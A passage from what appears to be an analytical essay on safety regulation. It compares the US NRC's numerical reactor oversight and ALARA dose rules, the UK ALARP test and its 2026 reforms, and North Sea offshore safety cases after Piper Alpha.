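The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of some of these signs but had not understood their importance. The NRC had also sent fewer inspectors and asked fewer questions because it regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer, which made it less likely to discover that this view was wrong.

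The GAO also criticised the risk estimate behind the decision to delay the shutdown. The estimate covered only the cracked nozzles because nobody at the NRC knew about the cavity. The NRC had no specific guidance on whether to close a plant, so staff used the framework of Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the agency had written for licence changes. The GAO concluded that the estimate was flawed and too low, but still exceeded the level of risk the agency generally accepted. NRC analysts later put the chance of core damage in the year before the discovery at about 6 in 1,000, which is 60 times the threshold for a red finding. The NRC eventually issued a red finding.

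The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, had already reported in December 2002 that the NRC had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. In the Inspector General's view, staff had informally come to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, though the law required them only to find that they lacked reasonable assurance of safety. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about their inspections of the lid.

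Numbers therefore did little to protect Davis-Besse, since the indicators did not detect the corrosion and officials overrode the risk estimate. But because the risk limit was published, the GAO could show that they had overridden it. If the guidance had only required continued operation to be reasonable, the auditors could only have offered their own opinion against the staff's. However, the GAO examined the decision only after the near-disaster.

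### Whether the reactors became safer

US plants seldom receive ratings worse than green. Of the 95 reactors that the NRC assessed for 2025, 90 were in the best performance category and five in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International. King's chart shows no more than 30 findings worse than green nationwide in any year, and the yearly average since 2015 is about 70 per cent lower than it was from 2000 to 2014. So many green ratings could mean that the plants are safe or that the thresholds are easy to meet, and the ratings alone cannot show which.

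King and his staff have better evidence in the *accident sequence precursors*, the faults and events that NRC analysts judge to have brought a plant measurably closer to core damage. The yearly number of precursors has fallen by about 60 per cent since 2000, and the criteria for counting them have stayed much the same. Unplanned scrams have fallen by about half since the first five years of the process, with a slight rise recently. Thirteen reactors closed in the period and four started or restarted, but King found essentially the same trends per reactor. Weaver, one of the five commissioners who head the agency, cites these figures as proof that performance has improved (*Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*). Crowell, another commissioner, adds that workers' collective radiation dose has also fallen (*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*).

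Precursors come close to an independent check, like the patient survey that Bevan and Hood used for English hospitals, because owners get no better colour rating for having few of them. They are not fully independent, since the analysts rely on the owners' event reports and on similar risk models. The fall in white, yellow and red findings is weaker evidence. King attributes some of it to new thresholds for security findings, and much of the rest to plant modifications that make any given equipment failure less risky. After Fukushima, for instance, owners bought portable pumps and generators, which lower the calculated risk of many faults in the same way as the hand-opened valve. The actual risk falls as much only if crews can connect the equipment in time.

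Even if the reactors are safer, the oversight process may not be the cause. It began at every reactor in April 2000, so there is no comparison group. The industry also had other reasons to improve, because unplanned shutdowns are expensive and the owners have their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The evidence shows only that measured safety improved under numerical oversight, including on the most independent of the measures. This counts against the idea that enforcing the numbers for twenty-five years must have made them meaningless.

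The NRC has used the improvement to justify inspecting less. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that the commissioners approved a smaller inspection programme on 25 March 2026. The programme and related changes cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Engineering team inspections, which look for hidden design faults, will take place every three years instead of annually. King had presented the inspection effort as roughly constant, at 2,165 hours a site in 2000 and 2,012 now. Crowell called this somewhat misleading, because the hours had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012.

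The commissioners also approved a change to how inspectors decide whether a fault is more than minor, a judgement that had been inconsistent from the start despite years of surveys and training. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), inspectors now use numerical thresholds at this early stage, so low-risk issues drop out sooner. Weaver expects more consistent decisions but concedes that fewer green findings will probably appear in public reports. Crowell also voted for the change, but noted that some faults will now appear only in the owner's list of problems to correct. An NRC staff member had objected that minor faults could grow into serious ones unnoticed. Crowell asked the staff to specify by the end of 2026 what evidence would show that the changes had done harm.

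Davis-Besse gives his worry some support, because the early signs there were in the owner's files. A green finding has little effect on a plant's rating, but it leaves a public record that outsiders can follow. The new numerical threshold makes inspectors more consistent, but it also removes some of the evidence that could show the threshold is wrong. The staff had planned to begin by completely revising the performance indicators, which might have filled the gap. They dropped that plan after the industry replied that the NRC already had access to the plant data it needed.

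The NRC also grades its own oversight by colour. According to Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, 12 of its 17 measures were green for 2025, two were yellow and three were red. One of the red measures was for completing routine inspections. The staff attributed all three reds to the government shutdown late in the year and did not regard them as a sign of decline. They may well be right, but a plant owner who gave a similar explanation for a red indicator would still expect an inspection.

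### Radiation doses and the end of ALARA

For radiation doses, American law has combined numerical limits with a duty. A worker may receive at most 5 rem a year and a member of the public 0.1 rem, the rem being a unit of dose weighted by its effect on the body. Below those limits, licensees must still keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, the American relative of Britain's ALARP. (British regulators likewise publish numerical guide values for nuclear sites alongside the duty.)

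ALARA follows from the *linear no-threshold model*, which holds that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe. At the commonly used rate of 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 people exposed to one rem, a worker who receives 1 rem has an added risk of 0.05% and a worker who receives 2 rem has an added risk of 0.1%, although both doses are well inside the limit. If the model is right, the limit is only the most risk the law allows, and lowering a dose further always reduces the risk.

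On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA and to "specifically consider adopting determinate radiation limits". The NRC responded with a proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, published in the Federal Register on 15 July 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). In it the NRC considers and rejects a "go/no-go" system, in which a licensee would only have to show that doses were below the limit. Such a system requires a dose below which radiation does not cause cancer, and there is no scientific consensus that one exists. The NRC cites a 2020 analysis which found that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of the yearly limit for workers. The NRC therefore proposes to keep the linear model and the main dose limits.

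The NRC proposes to delete ALARA. It considers the duty too subjective, since nobody can tell when a licensee has done enough, and says this invites selective or inconsistent enforcement. Its main evidence is that licensees differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a given dose, and generally spend far more than the NRC's own benchmark. The NRC argues that firms afraid of penalties did too much, adopting any available means of cutting doses whether or not it was reasonable. It does not suggest that they exploited a vague duty to do too little, which is the usual complaint about judgement. In 2021 the NRC refused petitions to drop ALARA, saying that the duty required reasonable measures and not the lowest possible dose. It still reads the duty that way, but no longer expects a clarification to change how people apply it.

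The NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach" that requires specific actions at specific doses. Licensees must give radiation training to workers expected to receive more than 0.1 rem a year, and must monitor the doses of those expected to receive more than 0.5 rem. Most of these steps are already law. Planned guidance would let licensees apply a cost test to any further steps, set at $5,200 for each person-rem avoided (one person-rem is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people). At 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, that values an avoided death at about $10 million.

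Suppose a shield costs $60,000 and would save 10 person-rem over its life. That is $6,000 per person-rem, so the licensee may leave it out. If the shield saved 12 person-rem, the cost would be $5,000 per person-rem and it would pass the test. The result depends on a forecast of how many people will work near the shield and for how long, much as the colour of a finding can depend on the recovery rate. Devanney, a fierce critic of the linear model, makes the same point from the industry's side in *Reconsidering LNT*, arguing that the regulator will still decide whether the licensee's assumptions are reasonable and so will not change its behaviour. He is probably right that the regulator will keep its discretion, but a published price per person-rem narrows the argument, because both sides must now dispute particular quantities.

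Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Reuters that the proposal would expose workers and the public to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money" (The Daily Record, *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation*, 2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects little change at existing reactors and faster design of new ones. The NRC estimates that the industry would save about $9.5 million a year. This is a small sum across 95 reactors and many other licensees, which fits Nieh's expectation better than Lyman's, but the estimate leaves out anything the NRC could not quantify.

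The proposed change for radioactive releases from plants is more definite. Licensees now design for a dose of at most 0.01 rem a year to the most exposed neighbour, and the NRC would raise this to 0.025. The NRC calculates that 70 years at the new level would add 8.7 in 10,000 to a person's risk of fatal cancer, compared with 3.5 in 10,000 at the current level. The 1986 goal is 0.1 per cent of an ordinary lifetime risk of about 20 per cent, or 2 in 10,000. The comparison is rough because the goal applies to the average person in the area, while the dose is for a hypothetical neighbour with the highest exposure. A licensee that exceeded 0.025 rem would have to consider corrective measures, but if these cost too much, it could propose its own higher figure below the public limit of 0.1 rem.

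If firms let doses drift up towards the limits, dose records should show it, as the ambulance records showed a spike at eight minutes. But under the proposal, plants whose releases stayed below 0.025 rem would keep the data on site for inspectors instead of sending the NRC a yearly report, and the NRC would add a threshold for reporting workers' doses. Comments closed on 31 August 2026. McDermott (2026) wrote in July, in the Associated Press report *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, that the NRC expected to finish the rule within months and that the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA.

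## UK nuclear sites: reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable

The NRC proposes to delete its requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, but every employer in Britain has a similar duty. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires them to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which British regulators treat as the same test as "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces this duty on nuclear sites. Operators of nuclear installations need a licence from ONR, and the standard licence requires an adequate safety case, which ONR's inspectors assess.

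### The test, step by step

The Court of Appeal defined "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a coal miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed. It held that the term is narrower than "physically possible" and that the employer must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. An employer who leaves out a safeguard must prove a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The employer must therefore adopt a measure even if the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk averted.

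The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates many other workplaces and once included the nuclear inspectorate, explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* that inspectors usually start by comparing a firm's precautions with *relevant good practice*. This means the standards that HSE, after talking to employers, trade associations and unions, has accepted as satisfying the law for that kind of risk. The comparison settles most cases without the weighing described above. A firm that wants to do something else must show that its alternative controls the risk at least as well.

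Good practice may not cover everything if the technology is new or the plant is complex. The inspector then asks what more the firm could do, and presumes that the firm will do it unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. Common sense is often enough to decide this. HSE gives the extreme examples of spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees, which is obviously grossly disproportionate, and spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people, which is obviously proportionate. In harder cases, mostly in high-hazard industries, analysts convert both the risk and the sacrifice into money. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects a measure once its cost exceeds its benefit, but ALARP requires the cost to exceed the benefit by a wide margin, which grows with the size of the risk. The result is still only one consideration among several.

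Under this order, a firm cannot use a favourable calculation to avoid a well-established control, which makes one kind of gaming difficult. But as a result, the calculation matters most at unusual plants, where the inspector has the least to compare it with.

### Three bands of risk

In 1987, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power. HSE responded with a framework of three bands. A risk in the top band is *unacceptable*. A risk in the middle band is *tolerable* only if the firm has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A risk in the lowest band is *broadly acceptable*, and regulators will not press for further reductions. ONR restates the boundaries in the consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). The unacceptable band starts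 at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both.

Inspectors use the Safety Assessment Principles to judge safety cases. The 2014 edition, which the draft would replace, contains nine "numerical targets" that express the bands as quantities such as a yearly dose or the frequency of a serious accident. Each target has a *basic safety level*, which marks the edge of the unacceptable band, and a *basic safety objective*, which marks the edge of the broadly acceptable band.

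ONR expects a new facility to meet every safety level. An older one may run above a level only if the operator can show that no reasonably practicable step would reduce the risk in the short term, and has a plan to reduce it as soon as possible after that. Once a risk is down to the objective, ONR stops spending inspectors' time on it, but the law still requires the operator to make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable. Only two of the safety levels are also legal limits: 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year for a worker and 1 mSv for a member of the public. Ten millisieverts make one rem. The British limit for workers is two-fifths of the American one, and the two countries' limits for the public are the same.

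John Fingleton, an economist who led a government taskforce on nuclear regulation, explains in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* how the regulators arrived at the dose objective for people living near a site. They started from the broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million a year. Under the linear no-threshold model, the risk of a fatal cancer is 5 per cent per sievert, so the corresponding dose is 0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv, a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and one transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv.

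The values for accidents get stricter as the harm increases. For accidents at one facility that would give someone off the site a dose of 0.1 to 1 mSv, ONR's draft sets the safety level at once a year and the lower value at once in 100 years. For doses above 1,000 mSv, the two values are once in 10,000 years and once in a million years. For accidents that would eventually kill 100 people or more, they are once in 100,000 years and once in 10 million years.

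*Too Close To Home* (2026), by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes one British number that works as a pass-or-fail test, the limit on population near a reactor. The assessor counts the people within 30 kilometres of the site, in one-kilometre rings and twelve segments, and gives more weight to those nearby. The weights reflect the dose each person would receive from a hypothetical release if nobody took protective measures. A site fails if any segment exceeds the equivalent of 5,000 people per square kilometre, or if any circle around the reactor exceeds the equivalent of 1,000. Developers can work out the result in advance and cannot improve it by argument. But the score is no better for a reactor that would release much less in an accident, and the industry resents this.

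### A worked example

Suppose 100 workers on a site each face a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of dying in a certain kind of fire. A new fire-suppression system would halve that risk for the site's remaining 20 years and cost £400,000. Without the system, the expected number of deaths is 100 × 20 × 1/10,000 = 0.2, so the system would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £200,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the system.

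The ALARP test multiplies this benefit by a disproportion factor. In practice, according to Fingleton, the factor is 10 at the safety level and 1 at the objective. With a factor of 3, the operator must spend up to £600,000, and therefore has to buy the system. (The £2 million and the 3 are assumptions for the example.)

Suppose the operator's analyst revises the estimate of how often such fires start to a quarter of its earlier value. The system would then prevent only 0.025 of a death, so the benefit falls to £50,000 and the most the operator must spend falls to £150,000. The law no longer requires the system, although nothing on the site has changed. A cut of just over a third would also have removed the requirement. If the inspector also accepts a lower factor, say 2 instead of 3, because the risk now looks smaller, the limit falls to £100,000.

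The new estimate may be correct, but outsiders would struggle to notice if it were wrong. Both 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 40,000 are in the tolerable band, so the revision does not cross a published limit. The false readings in Gujarat clustered below a limit, but manipulated estimates here would not, because under ALARP each measure has its own threshold, which depends on its cost, the number of workers, the life of the plant and the disproportion factor. Only someone with access to the operator's analysis could find the change, which makes this a clear case of concealed gaming.

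Inspectors do have that access, and ONR's draft gives them ways to test the figures. For instance, assumptions about how long people spend in a dangerous area should appear in the site's formal controls. If the analyst assumes that workers are in a building for 5 per cent of the time, the site needs a rule that limits them to that, and an inspector can compare the rule with the access records. An assumption about how often a rare fire starts is much harder to check.

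An operator can also manipulate the calculation by understating the plant's remaining life. If it says that the plant will close in two years, the benefit of the fire system is only £20,000 and the limit is £60,000. It can then postpone the closure every two years and repeat the calculation. The plant could run for 20 years without a system that the operator would have had to buy at the start if it had declared the full 20 years. ONR tells inspectors not to accept a short duration as the sole justification for a raised risk and to be cautious if the operator keeps extending the period. Operators also may not justify a temporary peak in risk only by averaging it over a longer time.

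### Reverse ALARP

An operator can use the same arithmetic to argue for removing an existing safeguard. Suppose the site bought the fire system and spends £12,000 a year on its upkeep. Under the original estimate, the system brings a benefit of £10,000 a year, so with a factor of 3 the operator must spend up to £30,000 a year to keep it. Under the revised estimate, that limit falls to £7,500, and the operator could claim that the upkeep is grossly disproportionate and switch the system off.

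Safety specialists call this *reverse ALARP*, and British regulators generally reject it. The duty is to reduce risk, and an operator that has run a safeguard for years has already shown that it is practicable. A firm could also use the argument to remove its safeguards one at a time, because each removal would have only a small effect on the estimate, much as an American owner might split one large increase in risk into many small ones.

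The objection has limits. HSE accepts weaker controls if sound evidence shows that a hazard is significantly smaller than people had thought, provided that the new arrangements are still ALARP. A firm may also drop a voluntary standard that goes beyond good practice. An inspector therefore has to judge whether a lower estimate reflects better knowledge or a wish to save money, as in the fire example. Strict resistance to reverse ALARP also gives operators a reason to resist installing new safeguards if they expect to have to keep them for good, and it can let old safeguards accumulate after they have lost most of their value.

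### The charge of excess caution

The government announced Fingleton's taskforce in February 2025 to speed up nuclear projects, and the taskforce delivered its final report that November, with 47 recommendations. Fingleton calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and considers regulation central to its decline as a nuclear power. In his view, operators and inspectors have concentrated on "as low as" and neglected "reasonably practicable", so ALARP sometimes works as a ratchet. He does not accuse operators of using ALARP to do too little.

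Fingleton's clearest evidence concerns the guide values. Officially, an objective only marks the point at which inspectors stop pressing for more. But the regulators called the figures "targets" and "objectives" and said they reflected modern standards and expectations, so inspectors and operators came to treat them as requirements. In 2006 the regulators lowered the dose objectives because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk from a given dose had hardly changed. Soviet planners also tightened targets after performance improved, and managers held back output in response. In Fingleton's account, nuclear operators instead met the stricter figures, and consumers and taxpayers bore the cost.

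Fingleton describes a similar drift in relevant good practice. Some people in the industry mistakenly call it "regulatory" good practice, which he finds telling. The latest plant design helps to define good practice for the next, so standards rise even if the danger does not. When Hitachi-GE sought approval for its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, the spent fuel pool was high in the building, as is normal for that type. Some ONR inspectors objected that good practice was the 30-centimetre lift limit at Sizewell B, a fundamentally different design. One alternative was a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense.

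Hitachi-GE also added filters to the ventilation in two areas of the same reactor. Fingleton says that they cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he means the limit for the public, the filters reduced the dose to the most exposed person by 0.0001 mSv a year, which lowers their risk of a fatal cancer by 5 in a billion. At £2 million per death and a disproportion factor of 10, that reduction is worth 10p a year for each person who receives such a dose. A rough calculation would have shown that ALARP did not require the filters, but Fingleton found that operators seldom calculate the cost and usually argue in words.

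He gives several reasons why firms do not challenge the regulator. An inspector may say that a proposal is not good enough without saying what would be, and meeting the objection often looks easier than contesting it. New companies worry about their reputation with the regulator. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly, so it has little financial reason to cut costs. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, however, argued for less demanding earthquake protection at a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months.

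These incentives help to explain why British nuclear operators might not exploit the weaknesses in the fire example. A firm gains from a convenient risk estimate only if it keeps the money it saves. If customers or taxpayers pay for the safeguards, the firm gains more from an easy approval, and supplying more documents is one way to get it. Fingleton argues that safety cases, which should help operators understand their own plants, have become a paper exercise for regulators. Documents that impress an inspector without reducing risk meet the definition of gaming, even if nobody intends to deceive.

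Fingleton's evidence has its own bias. He took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. He also gave no references for the consultation responses or the evidence supporting his case studies, partly so that people could speak openly, so outsiders cannot check them. Firms readily report safeguards that cost them too much, but nobody reports an inspector who accepted a weak safety case until something goes wrong. A review of delay and expense will therefore find too much caution, and disaster inquiries have the opposite bias.

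### Replies from regulators, unions and engineers

Most people working in the system accepted at least part of the criticism. Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), in which ONR explains its response, repeats without objection the finding that the framework had become more process-heavy than the risks warranted. ONR had begun to revise its principles in September 2025, between the taskforce's interim and final reports. In its 2026/27 corporate plan, it welcomed the chance to work differently but insisted that safety remained paramount and that its decisions would stay independent. Defenders of the old guide values were right that, as a matter of policy, the values were only guidance to inspectors on when to stop, but this does not answer the complaint that people treated them as something else.

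The union Prospect (2026), which represents engineers and other specialists, welcomed the government's plans to simplify regulation. The Hazards Forum, a British engineering body, went further on paperwork. Its *Risk regulation and innovation* puts offshore safety cases at 400 to 800 pages, which very few of the workers they protect will ever read. Firms avoid revising them because a revision reopens questions the regulator has already settled. The Forum would accept a single line of justification for risks below a low threshold. This would save a great deal of work, but firms would also gain more from an estimate that puts a risk below the threshold.

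*A new path for nuclear*, an article in the British Safety Council's magazine, treats excessive paperwork as a danger in itself. It cites research on control rooms where operators with little else to do concentrate on compliance and become expert at passing audits while losing touch with the plant. If the same happens on nuclear sites, an inspector who mainly reads documents would see an improvement while safety declined.

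The sharpest disagreement came from Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex, who argue in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), a policy brief reposted on the website nuclear-news, that the reforms rest on assumption rather than evidence and play down safety risks. They also suspect that pressure to sustain the industry that supports Britain's nuclear submarines is driving the policy. Their point about evidence is fair. Fingleton himself praises the sector's safety record, and the government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* describes the British system as internationally recognised for its outcomes. A good record is compatible with either necessary or excessive caution, and individual case studies cannot settle how much caution Britain could safely give up.

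HSE's guidance gives another reason to doubt how much new wording can achieve. HSE had already warned its inspectors that ALARP does not require standards to rise continually, that the practice of a few very careful firms does not bind all the others, and that the law does not demand every conceivable barrier. If nuclear inspectors and operators gradually fell into these errors anyway, it was probably more because of their incentives than the text.

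### Reforms since March 2026

The government published its response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), on 13 March 2026 and promised to implement the recommendations by the end of 2027, subject to parliamentary time. It kept ALARP, the legal dose limits and the linear no-threshold model, but agreed that the nuclear sector's use of the risk bands had drifted towards excessive caution. It promised an independent panel of experts to define the terms for nuclear sites by June 2026.

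Fingleton wanted ministers to direct regulators to treat any broadly acceptable risk as ALARP unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to. He considered a complete safe harbour for low doses, but decided the direction would be enough. The UK government instead expects regulators to implement the panel's advice "as appropriate", and says it will take further action if this does not have the intended effect.

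The UK government also departed from Fingleton's recommendation to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. That test would take into account the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm, the cost, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. The government chose instead to keep the phrase and define it in legislation. It promised to consult by the summer of 2026 and to finalise any change by the end of the year. The case law is unsettled, because *Edwards* requires a gross disproportion but Lord Mance, in the Supreme Court case *Baker v Quantum* (2011), called that phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, connects his remark to Fingleton's proposal.

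In the fire example, if "proportionate" means a factor of 1, the operator need spend only £200,000 and can leave out the £400,000 system without manipulating the estimate. If Parliament keeps a margin and defines it as a factor of 3, the operator has to keep the system. Publishing the factor would expose some gaming, since an auditor could repeat the calculation and check whether the operator had applied it correctly. But an analyst would also know how far the estimated frequency has to fall to justify leaving the system out. Ederer, Holden and Meyer's work on opaque incentives suggests that some uncertainty about the factor makes it harder to adjust the estimate to reach a chosen result, but that uncertainty affects honest operators too.

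Ministers also want ONR to be able to consider national security, climate and economic growth. These are reasonable concerns for a government, but each gives officials another reason to accept a risk and would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a decision followed from the safety evidence.

In June 2026, ONR introduced new guidance meant to restore safety cases as practical tools for operators (*Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026). On 27 July it opened a consultation on the Safety Assessment Principles. In the consultation document (ONR, 2026), numerical targets become "risk indicators" and basic safety objectives become "regulatory focus levels". ONR says the focus levels are not targets for operators, who may choose their own measures of risk.

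The ONR draft would also raise the yearly focus level for a member of the public from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv, and for employees who do not work with radiation from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv. At 5 per cent per sievert, 0.1 mSv carries a risk of 5 in a million a year. The draft still describes the focus level as the edge of the broadly acceptable band, which it puts at 1 in a million, so the new public dose no longer follows from the risk boundary. ONR justifies the dose by the levels that occur around nuclear sites, how accurately they can be measured and the performance of modern designs. These are sensible reasons for not pursuing 0.02 mSv, but they make the figure a judgement about what is worth an inspector's time.

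A new name is unlikely to stop operators from aiming at the figure. Below the focus level, inspectors should seek no further improvements and only check that the risk estimate is credible, so operators have the same reason as before to get their estimates below it. The higher value may help more than the new name, because more sites can meet it honestly and so have less need to make overly optimistic assumptions.

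ONR's remaining change is a policy on good practice, *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*, published on 30 September 2026. According to ONR's announcement, relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe, and inspectors may draw on sources ranging from approved codes to practice in other countries and industries. This answers the complaint about treating one reactor's features as a rule for all. The wider choice of sources may also let an operator look for the most lenient precedent, so the inspector's judgement of what is relevant becomes more important.

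The reforms that define acceptable risk are behind schedule. The panel should have reported by June, but on 27 July ONR was still waiting for its findings and planned to update the risk framework once it had them. Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported at the end of September that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, with some of the risk definitions more than 90 days late. The consultation on gross disproportion does not appear to have opened. The Nuclear Regulation Bill, which will carry many of the changes, was in the King's Speech in May, but 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) noted in July that ministers had released very little detail.

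ONR's own work has moved faster, but it is behind its original schedule. ONR (2025) first planned to publish the revised principles in the summer of 2026. Its consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 for the final text. In September, ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste disposal in England, reported their plans for the reforms to the Chancellor (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). The Environment Agency warned that it would need enough nuclear experts to carry out the reforms alongside its existing work. If the panel's findings come too late for the December text, inspectors may have to apply new guide values before anybody has settled which risks they represent. ONR has left open a further revision after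 publication.

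## Offshore oil: safety cases after Piper Alpha, injury rates before Deepwater Horizon

Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform off the north-east coast of Scotland, exploded on 6 July 1988. The night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil towards the fire, large gas pipelines burst in the heat, and 167 men died, many of them in living quarters that had filled with smoke. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led Britain to replace most of its detailed offshore rules with safety cases, a rare instance of a whole industry moving from fixed rules to judgement.

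### What Cullen found wrong with the rules

Before the Piper Alpha disaster, the Department of Energy applied one rigid set of regulations to every installation and enforced it by inspection, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety management changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). Platforms differ in age, layout and contents, so an operator could comply with every rule and still have a dangerous combination of hazards that no rule addressed.

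Inspectors had visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again a few weeks before the explosion. Steinzor (2011), in *Lessons from the North Sea*, quotes Cullen's verdict that these inspections were "superficial to the point of being of little use" as a test of safety. They had missed obvious faults. Cullen partly blamed staff shortages and poor guidance, but he also doubted whether such inspections could ever assess how an operator managed safety. The inspectors' department also had a conflict of interest, since it was responsible for both rapid oil production and workers' welfare. The Independent reported Cullen's view that the department's attachment to narrow rules had held back offshore safety by many years.

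Cullen published 106 recommendations on 12 November 1990 (Barrell, 1992), and the government accepted them all. Responsibility for offshore safety moved to HSE, and operators had to demonstrate that their platforms were safe. Supporters expected this to make companies think about their hazards instead of just complying with rules. Charles Woolfson, a critic of the industry, argued that oil companies were enthusiastic because they could use the language of "goal-setting" to win wide discretion, while dismissing any regulation with specific targets as old-fashioned.

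### From submission to acceptance

The operator first identifies how a major accident could happen, such as through a gas leak, a blowout (an uncontrolled flow from a well) or a ship collision, and usually hires consultants to estimate the risks. It then lists the *safety-critical elements*, the parts whose failure could cause or worsen a major accident, or that are meant to prevent or limit one. For each part it writes a *performance standard*, such as how quickly an emergency valve must close. In the safety case, the operator must also describe how it manages safety and show that it has reduced major risks to as low as reasonably practicable, or will do so.

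HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes the next stage. Operators of existing installations submitted 216 cases by the deadline of 30 November 1993, and two years later it became illegal to operate without an accepted one. HSE's assessors raised their concerns in "Issue Notes". A Level 1 note meant that HSE would not accept the case until the operator resolved the matter, and a Level 2 note meant that it might not. By March 1995 the assessors had issued 13 Level 1 notes and 575 Level 2 notes. Once HSE accepted a case, it planned its inspections of the installation around it.

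HSE then looked at what the notes had achieved in a limited sample of cases. About 10 per cent led to tangible improvements in equipment or management. Another 45 per cent led the operator to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45 per cent ended when the operator sent more information. So about nine notes in ten improved the document without changing the platform. Some of the rest mattered a great deal. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another company withdrew its drilling rig from British waters after it could not show that the rig's risks were tolerable. HSE also argued that operators improved their platforms before submission because they knew that assessors would probe the case. That is plausible, although HSE conceded that it could not easily quantify the effect.

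HSE's main estimate of the benefit came from thirteen cases with enough figures to compare risk before and after the planned work. Expected deaths on these installations fell by about 70 per cent, from 4 a year to 1.19, and three old platforms accounted for most of the reduction. But the operators and their contractors had calculated both figures. The thirteen installations had about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce, so if they were typical, the starting figure implied about 50 deaths a year across the industry, or a Piper Alpha every three or four years. British waters had seen one such disaster in nearly thirty years of production. The thirteen may have been unusually dangerous, or the "before" figures may have been too high, which would have made the improvement look larger. HSE warned that the calculations were uncertain and that commercial changes had contributed to the reduction.

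### Leaks, deaths and the missing baseline

A better test would use something inspectors or workers can observe. Leaks of oil and gas are a reasonable choice, because a leak that ignites can destroy a platform. Bob Lauder's 2012 paper for the industry trade body Oil & Gas UK, *Major Hazard (Asset Integrity) Key Performance Indicators in use in the UK*, gives the yearly counts from 1996. The number of minor leaks is the total minus the major and significant ones.

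| Year | All leaks | Major and significant | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 226 | 148 | 78 |
| 2000 | 270 | 125 | 145 |
| 2004 | 265 | 83 | 182 |
| 2008 | 157 | 61 | 96 |
| 2009 | 187 | 85 | 102 |
| 2011 | 126 | 51 | 75 |

Serious leaks fell by about two-thirds in fifteen years, which is good evidence that the platforms became less likely to catch fire. It is harder to tell how much of this was due to safety cases. The series begins just after the regime came fully into force, so it has no baseline from the years of detailed rules. Britain's oil and gas output also fell steeply after about 2000. In a campaign in 2000 and 2001, HSE investigated every reported leak, and serious leaks fell from 125 to 86 between 2000 and 2002.

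Minor leaks more than doubled between 1996 and 2004, while serious ones fell by 44 per cent. Workers may have become more willing to report small leaks, which would be a good sign. Or operators may have classed as minor some leaks that they would once have called significant. Lauder says the reporting criteria are well defined, which makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

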